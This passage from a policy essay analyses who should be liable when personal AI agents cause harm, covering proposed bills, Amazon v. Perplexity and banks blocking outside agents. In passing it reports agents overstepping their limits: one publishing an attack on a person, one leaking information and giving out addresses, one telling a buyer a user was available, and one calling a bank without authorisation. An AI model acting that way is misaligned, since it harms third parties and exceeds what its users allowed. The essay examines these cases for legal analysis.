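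The bill had not become law by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright wrote about it. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, also says it covers hacking incidents. Most social harms would fall outside it because they don't involve hacking. MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh in a published article, and the agent in the example about Ben used an inbox its user had connected.

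Other proposals go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. Reason objected in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that Hawley's AI bills would set back American AI and the economy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill of October 2026 would make developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

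The Trump administration has resisted new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law will keep AI companies careful. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Weil is concerned with laws that require intent. For a disclosure like the one about Ben, the law often doesn't cover the kind of harm done, and a rule about whose intent counts would not change that.

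### Provider or user

The best reason to hold the provider liable is that it can prevent some harms far more cheaply than users can. It can test an agent on thousands of simulated inboxes and correct a fault for everyone at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent has a million users, and each year it leaks information for one in 1,000 of them, with each leak costing another person $500. The harm totals $500,000 a year, or 50 cents per user. A check that prevents most of the leaks is well worth $200,000 to build, but few users would spend an evening on their settings to remove a 50-cent risk, especially one that falls on somebody else.

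A provider can also insure against the harms it fails to prevent and spread the premium over all its customers. A victim can usually find the provider, whereas Shambaugh could not find the person running MJ Rathbun.

One argument for holding users liable is that they choose the task and benefit from it. They also know things that no test could reveal, such as that Ana has been avoiding a mutual friend. If only providers were liable, users would have less reason to keep Ben's email away from the agent or to read what it writes. A user could also ask the agent to tell a convenient lie and leave the provider to pay for the harm.

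A defender of provider liability can answer that a user who knows a fact may have no chance to use it. Robb knew that he wasn't available, but he didn't see the message telling the buyer that he was. He could have refused to choose "Allow Always", but Meta designed that option and explained it so badly that it later promised a clearer explanation. This argument doesn't apply to a user who has seen an agent give out addresses and leaves it running.

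Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of "the person or organization that deploys them". In most of his examples, a company uses AI to serve customers, so the deployer is easy to identify. The deployer of a personal agent is harder to identify, since Robb switched Muse on but Meta runs it. Schneier asks whether Visa, which is building shopping agents with OpenAI, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want.

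Provider liability can also leave users worse off. A company that had to pay for every hurtful message might make its agent ask the user about everything, or stop offering social tasks. The carer with four replies to send would lose more than most. This is a serious objection to making providers pay for all harm, but a much weaker one to holding them liable for faults that reasonable testing would have found.

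The most defensible rule would hold providers responsible for faults they could have found by testing, such as an agent giving addresses to strangers, and users responsible for what they asked for or had good reason to expect. If both contributed to the harm, the injured person should be able to recover full damages from either, leaving the provider and user to divide the amount between themselves. Otherwise someone like Ben would have to work out whether a design choice or a setting had caused the message, with no access to either. Many American states limit this kind of shared liability, so adopting the rule would often require a change in the law.

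Hawley's proposal divides responsibility similarly. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wants companies to be liable for designing agents recklessly and users for deploying them recklessly. But most of the social failures described here look like ordinary carelessness, which falls short of recklessness.

Companies could accept some responsibility without waiting for a law. Vogel proposes that they decide before launch who will investigate an unauthorised act, who can stop the agent, and how to compensate users. Loyal Agents notes that a company building an agent on somebody else's model can accept duties to its customers even if the model's maker accepts none. Both ideas would help Yeh with his cancellation fee. To help Ben, a provider would have to extend these commitments to people who aren't its customers.

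### When the platform has not agreed

A user who lets an agent into an account has given only their own permission. The company that runs the website may not want the agent there.

Before Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, in 2025, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Comet includes an optional AI agent that can shop for its user. Perplexity did not set the agent to identify itself as AI, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out. She found strong evidence that the agent had entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

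The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, that the user had done so here, and that the agent was "a tool, not a person". The agent took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions but never contacted Amazon's servers directly.

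Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September. The lawsuit had gone back to the trial court, so the ruling only lets Perplexity keep operating while the case continues.

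The decision is narrow. The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service, and a user who sends in an agent against those terms could lose the account or face a claim for breach of contract. That could leave users worse off than Perplexity. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this problem in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), and worries that people might have to check every website's rules before using an agent.

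Where an agent runs could also change the result. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reads the ruling as protecting agents that run on a shopper's own machine. OpenAI's dots and Instinct run on their own computers. When such an agent logs in to a website, the provider's machine may contact the website directly, which Perplexity's machines never did. A court could still find that the user gains access, rather than the provider, but it would need a further argument.

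An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), is closer to social tasks. The same appeals court held a company liable for causing messages to go to its users' Facebook friends after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had agreed to the promotion. The Perplexity judges distinguished the case, partly because the earlier court had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook's computers, but they did not overrule it. A provider whose agent writes to people's friends on Facebook after a warning therefore still risks liability.

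### Banks that turn agents away

The banks that objected to personal agents in October 2026 did so for a similar reason. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let unvetted outside agents in, and that Schwab's chief executive said his company was blocking unauthorised ones. One agent had telephoned a bank to make a complaint without authorisation. Vogel doesn't say whether the customer or the bank had failed to authorise it, and the employee who took the call might not have known either.

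Sacks's reply that customers had shared their data willingly answers the charge of hacking, but a bank still has to distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's, which can be hard when both log in with the customer's password. American rules generally protect customers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but not against transfers by someone to whom they gave their card or password, unless they have told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as "someone" in this sense, so neither the bank nor the customer can be sure who would bear a loss.

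These are good reasons to require agents to identify themselves and prove their authority, but not necessarily to exclude them all. A discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026 would let people designate an AI agent to act for them on large platforms. Warner's office (2026) says the Federal Trade Commission would keep a registry of trusted agents, and agents would have to make clear to websites that they had valid authorisation. DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) notes that Warner had not formally introduced the bill by 1 July.

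### Shops and social platforms

Zhang and Xu argue that the best rule depends on the kind of platform the agent enters. If the platform can exclude any agent, it can wait until users and providers have invested in one, then demand a share of the benefit or shut the agent out. Because users and providers expect this, they invest too little. Letting users bring in any agent they like avoids this problem but leaves third parties exposed. Zhang and Xu think this exposure matters more where identity, the privacy of people's social connections or harm to outsiders is at stake.

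That gives social platforms a stronger case than shops for refusing agents. When an agent buys a kettle from Amazon, the main parties are a customer who wanted the kettle and a company that set the price. In a group chat, an agent reads what everyone else wrote and answers people who may think they are talking to a friend. Those people can't change the user's settings to protect themselves, and the platform may be the only party able to act for them.

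A platform can also have selfish reasons for refusing agents. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says Amazon wanted to keep Comet out because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising. Amazon also has its own AI agents. Meta owns Facebook, WhatsApp and Muse, so a rule that excluded other companies' agents to protect users' friends would also protect Muse from competition. Meta's concern for those friends would be more convincing if the company held Muse to the same rule.

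Zhang and Xu propose a certification scheme under which a platform could not refuse a certified agent merely because it was automated, but could refuse one that ignored limits or exposed other people's data. For a social platform, the standard could require agents to label their messages and to leave friends' messages out of long-term memory. A company that refused an agent meeting this standard only to protect its advertising would have trouble explaining why.

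No platform controls email in this way. Ana's mail provider can filter out spam, but it has no reason to block a single polite message from her friend's usual address.
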